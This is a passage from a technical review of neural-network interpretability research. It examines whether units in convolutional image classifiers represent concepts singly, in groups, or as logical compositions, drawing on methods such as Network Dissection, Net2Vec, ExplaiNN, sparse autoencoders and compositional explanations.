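$$g(f(x))=g'(Qf(x)),\qquad g'(r)=g(Q^{\mathsf T}r)$$

so a rotated network exists that gives exactly the same answers. If interpretable directions were everywhere, the rotated axes would match about as many concepts as the original units. They matched 80% fewer. Smaller rotations led to smaller losses.

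Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation on a network trained on another set of scenes and on one trained on ImageNet, ten times each, and the number of concepts fell in both. They also retrained the top layers of a scene network that had 50.3% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones, so the top layers can learn to use either.

The results probably differ from the earlier study's because the two studies measured meaning differently. The earlier study relied on the images that activate a direction most strongly, and a few such images can make a direction look more specific than it is. For example, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a rotated direction that looked like a consistent head detector in its strongest patches, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than that of the best single unit.

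The rotation test is good evidence that single units in these networks are special compared with random directions, but it doesn't show that they are the best directions. A random direction in a space of 256 units mixes all of them, each with a typical weight of about 1/16. If the network encoded a concept in a group of five units, the rotation would scramble that group as thoroughly as it scrambles single units.

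How well units match concepts also depends on training. A version of the scene network with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, had far fewer detectors but slightly higher accuracy (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Many later networks use this technique, so their units may not be as easy to name as AlexNet's.

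### Weighted combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single filter for each concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer. They used AlexNet trained on ImageNet and the labels from Broden. To predict which positions belong to a concept, they computed

$$M(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

where A_k(x) is the activation of filter k, T_k is the same top-0.5% threshold as before, and the bracket is 1 if the filter exceeds it and 0 otherwise. The position counts as part of the concept if the output of the sigmoid σ is above 0.5. The weights w_k are learned separately for every concept. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a single-filter detector, so the two approaches are directly comparable.

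A combination of filters can always match the best single filter on the images used to learn its weights, so Fong and Vedaldi compared the two on other images. The combination did at least as well for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. On the easier task of predicting whether a concept appears anywhere in the image, it did at least as well for 85% to 90% of concepts in every layer. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or very small objects, which suggests that the weights were learned poorly for those concepts, not that one filter was enough.

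Across several networks trained on labelled images, combinations of filters scored two to four times as high as single filters. In networks trained without such labels, for example to predict sound from video, combinations scored five to six times as high.

Most concepts didn't need all the filters. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights and learned new weights for them. In the fifth layer, accuracy at marking a concept's position peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Accuracy at predicting whether a concept was present levelled off at around 50 filters for most types of concept. These counts describe what a linear classifier can use, which may differ from what the network uses. Still, they suggest that a group of about ten filters is a more reasonable place to look for an object than a single filter or the whole layer.

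Individual filters also represent several concepts. One filter in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, which form a sensible category without a common name. In the first layer, about 15% of filters were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts. Some of this sharing was unavoidable, because every concept has a best filter, even if it is a poor one, and the layer had more than ten concepts for every filter.

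The concepts with weights most similar to those for "dog" were "cat" and "horse" when the task was to mark positions, but "muzzle" and "paw" when the task was to predict presence. Fong and Vedaldi describe this second kind of neighbour as related by composition. But the neighbours of "wheel" on that task include "road" as well as "headlight" and "car", and neither a road nor a wheel is part of the other. A simpler explanation is that these things appear in the same photographs. The same ambiguity affects any grouping based on shared images.

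### How well do filters detect parts?

Composing wholes from parts requires detectors for the parts. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) looked directly for such detectors in an AlexNet fine-tuned to detect objects. They used 105 labelled parts of 16 kinds of object, such as cow heads and bicycle wheels.

They treated every local peak in a filter's activation map as a detection. Since a receptive field rarely has the shape of a part, they also trained a simple model to adjust each detection's position and size. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with the labelled box was at least 0.4. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful candidates, to search for the best combination of filters for each part. A combination pools the detections of its filters.

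The table gives the average precision over all 105 parts, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Layer | Best single filter | Best combination found | Filters in the combination | All filters at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 19.1 | 24.0 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 17.8 | 21.1 | 24.6 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 | 9.2 |

Combining filters helped most in the fifth layer, but the benefit varied greatly between parts. For people's heads, a single filter scored 58.2, and adding others did not help. For cow heads, the score rose from 24.6 to 41.7 with 34 filters. For horses' ears, it rose only from 6.1 to 6.6, so no group of filters detected them well.

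Only 34 of the 105 parts had a combination of filters that scored above 30, the level at which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues consider a part to have emerged. These were mainly large parts, such as torsos, or parts that distinguish the object, such as wheels. For 71 parts, some combination found at least half of the examples, though often with many false alarms. The researchers deliberately made the test easy by using images from the network's own training set, cropped to the object. Without the adjustment of position and size, the average score for single filters fell from 19.0 to 6.1.

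The genetic algorithm found filters that complemented each other. If one filter detects large wheels and another small ones, the pair covers more wheels than either alone, but the two need not be active at the same position or even on the same photograph. Choosing the same number of filters by their individual scores gave an average of 18.8, no better than using the single best filter, because the top filters often responded to the same appearance of a part. The most strongly co-active neurons may also be the most redundant, and ExplaiNN, which looks for neurons that fire together, could miss a complementary group or split it between several rules.

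Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people to name what each filter detects, showing them the ten images of each kind of object that activated it most strongly. On average, 7% of filters responded consistently to a part of a given object and about 10% to something else, such as a colour or several parts at once. These figures are much lower than the 76% of fifth-layer units that people could describe in the scene network, but they measure consistency within one kind of object. A unit that reliably detects buildings has a clear meaning overall, yet it may not respond consistently to anything in pictures of cows. Of the nine or so filters that contributed most to recognising each kind of object, 40% detected parts, so studies that examine only the most important filters will find a higher share of part detectors than the layer as a whole contains.

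### Groups that classes share

ExplaiNN needs no labels for parts, only the classes the network already predicts. One rule that Fischer and colleagues found leads from seven dog breeds (Japanese spaniel, Pekinese, Shih-Tzu, Lhasa, Affenpinscher, pug and Brabançon griffon) to the five neurons mentioned earlier, whose joint prototype shows a flat dog face. These neurons are in FC7, the last hidden layer of VGG-S.

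The algorithm grouped the flat-faced dog breeds because the same neurons were active on them, even though it had no category for such dogs. Network Dissection would have needed a label for flat faces to find this group.

It is less clear that the group represents the face in a way its members don't. An image optimised for five neurons has to satisfy more conditions than one optimised for a single neuron, so it may show a clearer dog even if the five were chosen arbitrarily. A useful control would be to compare the group's prototype with one for five other neurons that are active on dogs. More generally, it is uncertain how reliably a prototype reflects a unit's behaviour on real photographs.

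A second example is the Siberian husky and the malamute, which have similar fur patterns and heads. Fischer and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for huskies only, for malamutes only and for both breeds. The prototypes for the shared group show features the two have in common, while those for the husky group show a sharper, more defined head and those for the malamute group show fluffier fur. The groups correspond to a difference that matters for the classification, and researchers can use the rules to find it without guessing beforehand which breeds the network might confuse.

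A single class can also have several groups. For Great Danes, ExplaiNN returned three rules whose prototypes resemble types of the breed that look very different. A prototype for the whole class did not show this variety. But the groups are unlikely to correspond exactly to three separate sets of photographs. If they did, at most one could be active on more than half of the Great Danes, and a confidence threshold of 0.5 would exclude the other two. Either the groups overlap on many photographs or the search used a lower threshold.

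The meaning ExplaiNN assigns to a group also depends on the classes available. Fischer and colleagues compared VGG-S with a version fine-tuned to recognise 102 kinds of flower. In the original network, the groups linked to flowers had prototypes with almost the same shapes and patterns but less intense colours, and some contained eyes or beaks in both versions. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changed how the network routes information and added few new features. If so, a rule may link a group to a flower even though the network first learned the group's pattern from animals.

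### More features than units

Some units are polysemantic, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Neuroscientists call this property mixed selectivity. One possible cause is the kind of rotation described above, where two units each respond to a mixture of dogs and cars even though the network has enough units to represent dogs and cars separately.

Another possible cause is superposition. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) describe this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving features directions that aren't at right angles to each other. Fong and Vedaldi similarly argue that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are concepts needed to interpret a complex picture, so the network must use at least some combinations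 of filters.

Here is an invented case with three features and two units.

| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Cup | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 |

Both units are polysemantic, since unit 1 responds to dogs and cups and unit 2 to cars and cups. Together they can still distinguish the three objects, as long as only one is present. In the last row, a dog and a car together activate the units in the same proportion as a cup, only more strongly, so the pair can be mistaken for a cup. Superposition therefore works best if each feature is rare and few are present at once. With hundreds of units, many more directions can be almost at right angles, and such confusions become less severe.

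In this example, co-activation of units 1 and 2 is evidence of a cup, even though neither unit is specific to cups. This is the strongest reason to study groups. But the same co-activation can equally be evidence of a dog next to a car, in which case the units represent separate things that happen to be in the same photograph.

### Looking for better directions

If features lie along directions that mix several units, some directions should be easier to interpret than single units. Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the layer's 256 activation maps over the image, grouped the resulting vectors with k-means, and took each cluster centre as a direction. Wang and colleagues clustered the vectors at single positions in much the same way.

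They scored each direction by how similar its five most strongly activating images look according to LPIPS, a neural-network-based measure of visual similarity. To check this score, they compared it with an earlier experiment in which people saw the images that activate a unit most and least, then picked which of two other images would activate it strongly. LPIPS matched people's choices reasonably well for early layers, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.71, but less well for later ones, so the paper's main analysis uses only an early layer.

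The cluster directions scored higher than single units, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. They were also better at predicting which images would activate them when the test used moderate activations instead of only the strongest. The advantage was largest for similarity in average colour and smallest for membership in the same class, so the result is better evidence about simple visual features than about objects.

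Klindt and colleagues also added together the activity of the two units in every possible pair from the layer. Most pairs were harder to interpret than the more interpretable unit alone, but a sizable minority were easier. Correlated units benefited slightly more from pairing, though some uncorrelated pairs also produced very consistent images. Units that were already easy to interpret gained the least. At least by this measure, co-activation is a useful but weak guide to which units belong together.

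The advantage of cluster directions over single units does not by itself show that training placed features in superposition, because the gap was already there in the untrained networks used as a control. Clustering groups images with similar activations, so a cluster's top images should look alike even when the weights are random.

Sparse autoencoders are a more direct attempt to separate features in superposition. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input, here the activations x of a layer:

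$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Vh+c$$

Training chooses the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i h_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity in h, so the autoencoder tends to use only a few features to reconstruct each input. The list h is usually longer than x, so there can be more features than units. Each column of V contains one feature's weights on all the units in the layer. The method resembles the matrix factorisation described earlier, but it uses many images instead of one.

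*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used sparse autoencoders to find the curve detectors that exist only as combinations of units. But sparse autoencoders don't always perform best. On a measure used by Klindt and colleagues, k-means scored higher, averaging −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder they tried. Higher is better on this measure, but its scale is arbitrary.

### What this means for groups of whole neurons

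A direction gives every neuron a weight, which can be large, small or negative. ExplaiNN's groups are simpler, since a neuron is either in the tail of a rule or not. This makes them easy to read, but thresholding activations at 0 discards their strengths. Suppose one feature activates two neurons at 0.9 and 0.3 and another activates them at 0.3 and 0.9. Both features become a pair of 1s in ExplaiNN's table, while a method that keeps the strengths could distinguish them.

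Polysemantic neurons cause a further problem. ExplaiNN's score allows a neuron to be in the tails of several rules, but the search that Fischer and colleagues describe starts with at most one rule for each neuron in the earlier layer. A neuron that responds to cats and cars would then get a head with several cat breeds and several types of car, while one that responds only to cats would get a head with just the breeds. If the two heads differed by more labels than the search allows when it merges rules, the neurons would stay in separate groups even though both are active on every cat. ExplaiNN is therefore more likely to group neurons that respond to all the same classes than neurons that share only some of them.

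The columns of the search's table could be features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. These features are never negative and are mostly 0, so a threshold of 0 suits them well. The rules would then connect features in different layers, and a polysemantic neuron could contribute to several features. The rules would still depend on how faithfully the autoencoder reproduces the layer, and they would show only that features appear together, not that one is built from the other.

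## Does a logical description of a unit show that it is compositional?

Network Dissection gives each unit at most one label, such as "lamp". This can be misleading if the unit responds to several things, or only to some lamps. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Because the method doesn't examine earlier layers, this formula can be accurate even if the network has no separate detectors for water, rivers and blue for the unit to combine.

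### Building a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They used labels for 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. As in Network Dissection, they marked the pixels where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%.

Each concept also has a mask, which is 1 at the pixels with that label and 0 elsewhere. The logical operators combine masks pixel by pixel. "Water OR river" is 1 where either mask is 1, "water AND river" is 1 where both are, and "NOT blue" is 1 where the blue mask is 0. A formula's score is the IoU between its mask and the marked pixels.

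There are too many formulas to score them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every concept and operator, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. For unit 483, the paper gives these scores:

| Formula | IoU |
|---|---|
| NOT blue | 0.004 |
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
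| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 0.13 for the last formula, without explaining the difference.

"NOT blue" is a poor description by itself, but it helps here by excluding blue water, which the unit rarely marks. Suppose the unit marks 1,000 pixels and "water OR river" covers 3,000, with 520 in both. The IoU is 520/3,480, or 0.149. If 400 of the 3,000 pixels are blue and the unit marks only 20 of those, excluding blue raises the IoU to 500/3,100, or 0.161.

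The unit doesn't have to ignore blue water for this to happen. If it marked 48 of the 400 blue pixels, excluding blue would still raise the IoU to 0.151, even though the unit would be marking 12% of blue water and 18% of other water. In general, excluding a set of pixels raises the score if the unit marks less than this share of them:

$$\frac{\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

In the example, this is 13%. "AND NOT blue" can therefore describe a mild preference.

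### What kinds of formula appear

The average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Longer formulas added little. For example, the best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts reached 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to many kinds of sports field, but not football fields.

Some of this increase is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return a short one. The overlap also remains low. If the formula and the unit covered equally large areas, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that only 18% of each area overlapped the other. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations or concepts missing from the labels could explain the remaining mismatch.

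They also inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged 88 (69%) to be meaningful combinations and the other 40 (31%) to include unrelated concepts. The examples below are shortened to three concepts.

| Type of formula | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower |
| Similar appearance, but unrelated words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape (all have vertical rails) |
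| A special case of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Unrelated concepts | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

None of these types is part-whole composition. A lighthouse, for example, is an alternative to a skyscraper, not a part of one. The operators also can't express how separate parts relate, because AND requires both labels on the same pixel. No pixel shows both a wheel and a window, so "wheel AND window" covers nothing. A unit that detects cars from windows above wheels, like the one in InceptionV1, would probably get the label "car". Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for future work.

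### Testing the formulas on the network's behaviour

For each unit, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the images that activate it. Accuracy tended to be higher for units with a higher IoU (r = 0.31). The correlation is weak, accounting for about 10% of the variation between units, and could be due to the images themselves. Bathrooms, for example, may be easy to classify, and a unit that responds to them may also be easy to describe.

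In a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was negative (r = −0.60). The neurons that were easiest to describe often detected shortcuts, such as the word "nobody". A high IoU alone therefore doesn't mean that a unit helps the network answer correctly.

The researchers also used the formulas to design images to fool the network. The layer they studied feeds directly into the output, so its weights show how much each unit contributes to each class. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to "swimming hole". When they made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also detects ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room".

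These examples show that formulas can suggest which changes to an image will affect the network's answer. They are weaker evidence about individual units, because blue water changes the input to many units at once. The blue water also fooled other networks that Mu and Andreas tried, which suggests that the bias comes from the training photographs, but the igloo did not have the same effect across networks. Both tests concern what the unit contributes to the output, not how the network computes the unit's response.

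A formula should also hold for images outside the set used to find it. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) tested this in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, using a related method that searches for a logical description of the images that strongly activate a neuron. They labelled 64 dense-layer neurons in a scene classifier and collected new images from the web for each label. For 32 of the neurons, at least 80% of the new images with the matching label activated the neuron.

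But many of these neurons were not specific to their label. The "crosswalk" neuron had a median activation of 3.20 on pictures of crosswalks and 0 on pictures for other labels, whereas the medians for the "fence" neuron were 3.07 and 1.61. A label can therefore correctly describe some of what activates a neuron but leave out much of the rest.

### Default labels for weak activations

Mu and Andreas's formulas for image units describe only the strongest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used k-means to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best formula of up to three concepts for each range.

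An ordinary beam search took more than an hour per unit for one range. La Rosa and colleagues used the size and position of each formula's masks to estimate the highest IoU it could reach, then computed exact scores only for formulas that could still score highest, about 130 per unit instead of 40,000. This cut the time to under two minutes. The estimate never falls below the true score, so the shortcut doesn't discard the best formula in the beam.

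The next table shows the results for ResNet-18.

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The weakest activations had the highest scores, but their formulas were mostly lists of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, they got such formulas in every activation range. They call these default labels, because the search returns them when activations are random.

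Default labels can score highly because they cover so much of the image. If a formula covers half of all pixels and an activation range covers a third, their IoU would be 0.25 by chance. If each mask covered only 0.5% of pixels, it would be 0.0025. IoU scores for different ranges are therefore comparable only after accounting for mask size.

The researchers also tested a DenseNet-161 layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative and those near zero fall in the middle range. In that range, 95% of units had default labels, compared with 5% in each of the two extreme ranges. This suggests that default labels are associated with activations close to zero.

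ExplaiNN counts any output above zero as active. If weak activations in its networks are like those in La Rosa and colleagues' experiment, many of the 1s in its tables don't correspond to any concept that a short formula can describe. These activations may still affect the network's predictions. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the weakest range, 9.7% of predictions changed, compared with 13.8% for the strongest.

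Within a unit, stronger activations often had more specific formulas. Weaker activations tended to match general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and often surrounded the object that the strongest ones covered. This resembles the progression from simple to complex features across layers, but within one unit. A simple explanation is that neurons near an object have only part of it in their receptive field. In other units, different activation ranges had unrelated formulas. Unit 368, for example, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of 128 units had unrelated concepts across the five ranges, though they note that this judgement is subjective.

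### How far beam search falls short

About 1,200 concepts can be combined into more than 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. A beam search checks only some of these, and it can miss the best formula because it discards concepts that score poorly at first but would be useful later. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents the first search guaranteed to find the best formula under the usual assumptions.

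Their algorithm avoids scoring most of these by calculating limits. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, and two concepts cover 30 and 40 of them. Combined with OR, the concepts must cover between 40 and 70 of the marked pixels. Combined with AND, they can cover at most 30. The algorithm uses such limits to calculate the lowest and highest IoU that each partial formula could lead to. It discards a formula if its highest possible IoU is below the lowest possible IoU of another. For ResNet-18, it computed the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per unit on average. This took about 96 minutes per unit, similar to an ordinary beam search.

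The table shows how often the beam search missed the best solution, and the average IoU for the units where the two searches differed.

| Network | Not optimal | IoU, beam search | IoU, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The differences in IoU are small, but the formulas can differ in meaning. For unit 39 of ResNet-18, beam search returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.044. The best formula was "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", with 0.047. The first suggests that the unit detects bedding, while the second looks like a list of unrelated things. Mu and Andreas's count of meaningful units may therefore depend on very small differences in IoU.

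Two descriptions of a unit can also have nearly the same meaning but different logical structures. For unit 22 of DenseNet-161, beam search returned "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed", and the optimal search returned "(wall OR ceiling) AND attic". Both describe the upper parts of an attic, but only the first seems to show that the network excludes something.

The images may also leave part of an AND NOT term untested. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". No image showed a ball pit in a dining room, so the images provide no evidence that the unit would ignore one there. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU but applies the exclusion only to flowers.

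Even the optimal formula is only the best one for a given set of concepts and maximum length. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user choose any concepts and used a segmentation model to label the pixels, so formulas can include concepts that the human labels lack, such as vertical rails. For the strongest activations in a ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.079 with these labels and 0.070 with human ones. The higher score does not necessarily mean that the formulas were better, because the masks were also different.

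### From a formula to a mechanism

The search for a formula uses only the pixels that a unit marks and the pixels that have each label. If units in two networks mark the same pixels, they get the same formula, however differently the networks compute them. For example, one network might have earlier units for water, rivers and blue that each output 0 or 1, and combine them as

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a_{\text{water}}+a_{\text{river}}-2a_{\text{blue}})$$

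This unit is active on water and rivers unless they are blue. In another network, a single earlier unit might detect murky, rippled surfaces and pass its output on to the final unit. If the final units in both networks marked the same pixels, they would get the same formula, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", but only the first network would combine separate detectors.

The formula alone is therefore not evidence that unit 483 is compositional in this sense. Mu and Andreas warn against treating formulas as causal proof, and leave open how concepts form and combine across layers. To show that unit 483 computes its formula from earlier detectors, researchers would need to find that:

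- earlier units, or groups of units, respond to water, rivers and blue
- the connections from the water and river detectors to unit 483 are excitatory overall, and those from the blue detector inhibitory
- these inputs account for most of the unit's response on real images
- suppressing the blue detector makes the unit respond more to blue water.

ExplaiNN could help with the first step by finding neurons in earlier layers that are active together with unit 483. But it would probably miss the blue detector. If that detector inhibits unit 483, the two will rarely be active together, and ExplaiNN's rules only link neurons that are active together.

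Even without this evidence, researchers can use formulas to correct labels that are too narrow, as with the "bullring" unit, and to find biases such as the one about blue water. Formulas also suggest which earlier detectors to look for. For instance, the formula for unit 483 gives a reason to check whether a blue detector inhibits it, which the label "water" would not.

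## Do deeper units combine groups of earlier ones?

To learn how a network computes a unit's response, researchers have to relate units in different layers. They have tried using pictures of what each layer responds to, records of which units are active together, rules that predict later neurons from earlier ones, and the weights between units. Pictures are the weakest evidence and weights the strongest, though even a large weight needs interpretation.

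### Pictures of successive layers

Visualisation provided early support for the usual description of convolutional networks. Zeiler and Fergus helped popularise this approach in 2014 with images of what units in each layer respond to. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a widely shared picture of this type, with simple features in the lower layers and parts and objects in later ones.

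Such pictures suggest that later layers contain more complex features, but not that the network builds these from the simpler ones. A network can have an eye detector in one layer and a face detector in the next without any strong connection between them. The pictures can also be incomplete. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that if a filter responds to several patterns, gradient-based visualisation shows only one of them or a confused image.

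### Chains of co-active groups

Fischer and colleagues show two of ExplaiNN's chains of rules for VGG-S. Each runs from class labels through the last two hidden layers, FC7 and then FC6, to the last convolutional layer, CONV5.

The first chain starts from the label "totem pole". The prototypes for its groups in FC7 and FC6 resemble the carved animals on such poles. In CONV5, the groups belong to several filters that respond to different parts of the object. Some respond to wide or narrow vertical structures in the centre of the image, and others to the roof-like top with its carved eyes.

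The second chain starts from nine dog breeds, including the borzoi, the saluki and the English foxhound. Its prototypes in FC7 and FC6 show animals from the side. In CONV5, some groups respond to paws and pairs of legs at the bottom of the image, and others to horizontal edges that could be a dog's back. At the top of the image, the groups respond to shapes that resemble dog faces and clouds.

Fischer and colleagues interpret this chain as a sign of overfitting, because side views are common in the training photographs of these dogs. Overfitting usually means that a network does worse on new images, and the chain doesn't show whether this one does. If new photographs of these breeds also tend to be side views, the same features would still be useful. The clouds are a bigger problem for the claim about composition, because a cloud isn't part of a dog. The chains can therefore include things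 that merely appear in the same photographs.

Each chain also includes only one convolutional layer. Its three links run from the labels to FC7, from FC7 to FC6, and from FC6 to CONV5, and both FC layers are fully connected. Because no link joins two convolutional layers, the chains provide no evidence about whether edges combine into wheels or eyes. In both chains, the prototypes for FC7 and FC6 show much the same thing, so the step between these layers doesn't visibly assemble anything.

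A chain of strong rules also doesn't guarantee a strong connection between its ends. Suppose a group in FC7 is active on 70 of 100 totem pole photographs and on 630 other photographs. If a group in FC6 is active on 490 of these 700, both rules have a confidence of 70%. But all 490 could be among the 630 other photographs, so the FC6 group might never be active on a totem pole. The carved animals in the prototypes make this unlikely here. For other chains, researchers could check by measuring the confidence of a direct rule from the label to the last group.

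### Parts that keep their relative positions

Zhang and colleagues' explanatory graph covers the layers that ExplaiNN's chains leave out. It links patterns in different convolutional layers if they activate together and keep roughly the same relative position. Fischer and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to the dense layers or the output, so the two methods complement each other.

Each node in the graph is one pattern within a filter, because a single filter may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues used four of the later convolutional layers and divided each filter into 20 or 40 patterns. With 512 filters per layer, this gives about 61,000 nodes. The researchers set the number of patterns per filter in advance, so that number isn't evidence of how many things a filter detects.

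The method works down from the highest of these layers. It connects each pattern V to 15 patterns in the layer above, chosen because their positions best predict where V will be. If V' is one of these, the method models the position of V as

$$P(p_V\mid p_{V'})=\mathcal N\big(p_V\mid \mu_V-\mu_{V'}+p_{V'},\ \sigma_{V'}^2\big)$$

where μ_V and μ_V' are the usual positions of the two patterns, and p_V and p_V' are their positions in the current image. Suppose a horse's head is usually at (100, 60) and its ear at (110, 40), in pixels from the top left corner. If the head is at (150, 80) in a new photograph, the model expects the ear at (160, 60). With several patterns above it, the expected position is a weighted average of their predictions.

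To locate the ear pattern, the method multiplies the filter's activation at each position by the probability of finding the pattern there, and chooses the position with the highest product. A weak activation near the expected position can therefore be chosen over a strong one elsewhere. Activations that fit no pattern go to an extra "none" pattern. Training alternates for 20 rounds between assigning activations to patterns and updating the patterns' usual positions and connections.

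*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, states the assumption behind this design. If a filter's activation represents an object part, the network usually has other filters for neighbouring parts, and their activations should keep a stable position relative to it. Requiring this stability makes the graph more selective than co-activation alone. A cloud can be above a dog's head in one photograph and above its tail in another, so it should be harder to link to the dog than a paw is.

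The researchers tested whether the patterns could help locate animals' heads. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish one kind of animal from the background, and learned the graph from cropped photographs without labelled parts. Then they used three labelled heads for each kind of animal to select useful patterns. The table gives the average normalised distance between the predicted and labelled positions, so lower is better.

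| Photographs | Explanatory graph | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200-2011) | 0.086 | 0.233 |
| 30 kinds of animal (ImageNet) | 0.125 | 0.184 |
| Six kinds of animal (Pascal VOC) | 0.177 | 0.244 |

All methods had the same labels. Several were slightly better than the graph at locating cows' heads in the Pascal photographs. A version of the graph that mined its part patterns with supervision scored 0.092, 0.134 and 0.177 on the three sets, no better than the version that mined them without supervision.

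Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the distance between a pattern and labelled landmarks varied across photographs of birds. In VGG-16, this variation was 0.064 of the image diagonal for the graph's patterns and 0.140 for the peaks of single filters. Part of this difference comes from the method, which favors activations near their expected positions. The photographs were also cropped to the bird, so even a fixed point in the image would stay at a fairly stable distance from the head. Comparing the patterns with such a point would show how much the activations contribute.

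These results are good evidence that the convolutional layers contain information about parts and their layout. They are weaker evidence that later units use earlier ones, because the method does not analyze the weights. If a network detected heads and ears through completely separate pathways, the two patterns would still keep their relative positions, because ears are attached to heads.

### Predicting later neurons from earlier ones

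If a later neuron combines a small group of earlier ones, the group's activity should predict whether the later neuron is active. ExplaiNN's rules measure the reverse, and high confidence in one direction doesn't guarantee high confidence in the other.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested prediction directly with M-of-N rules, which predict that a neuron is active if at least M of N conditions on earlier neurons are true. In "2 of {A, B, NOT C}", for example, the conditions are that A is active, B is active and C is inactive, and at least two must be true. Unlike ExplaiNN's rules, M-of-N rules can include neurons that inhibit the later one.

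The search handles one later neuron at a time. It works as follows:

1. It picks the activation threshold that makes the later neuron most informative about the network's output.
2. For each earlier neuron, it picks the threshold that is most informative about the later neuron.
3. It adds NOT to the conditions for earlier neurons with negative weights.
4. It sorts the conditions by the size of their weights, from largest to smallest.
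5. It tries the first N conditions for every N, with every possible M, and keeps the rule with the lowest loss.

The loss is E + βC, where E is the share of images on which the rule is wrong, C is its complexity, and β controls how much complexity counts. For n earlier neurons, the complexity is

$$C=\frac{\log\big(M\binom{N}{M}\big)}{\log\big(m\binom{n}{m}\big)},\qquad m=\Big\lceil\frac{n+1}{2}\Big\rceil$$

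The numerator is the logarithm of the rule's length when written out in full. For example, a 3-of-4 rule has four alternatives with three conditions each, so its length is 12. The denominator is the logarithm of the longest possible rule's length.

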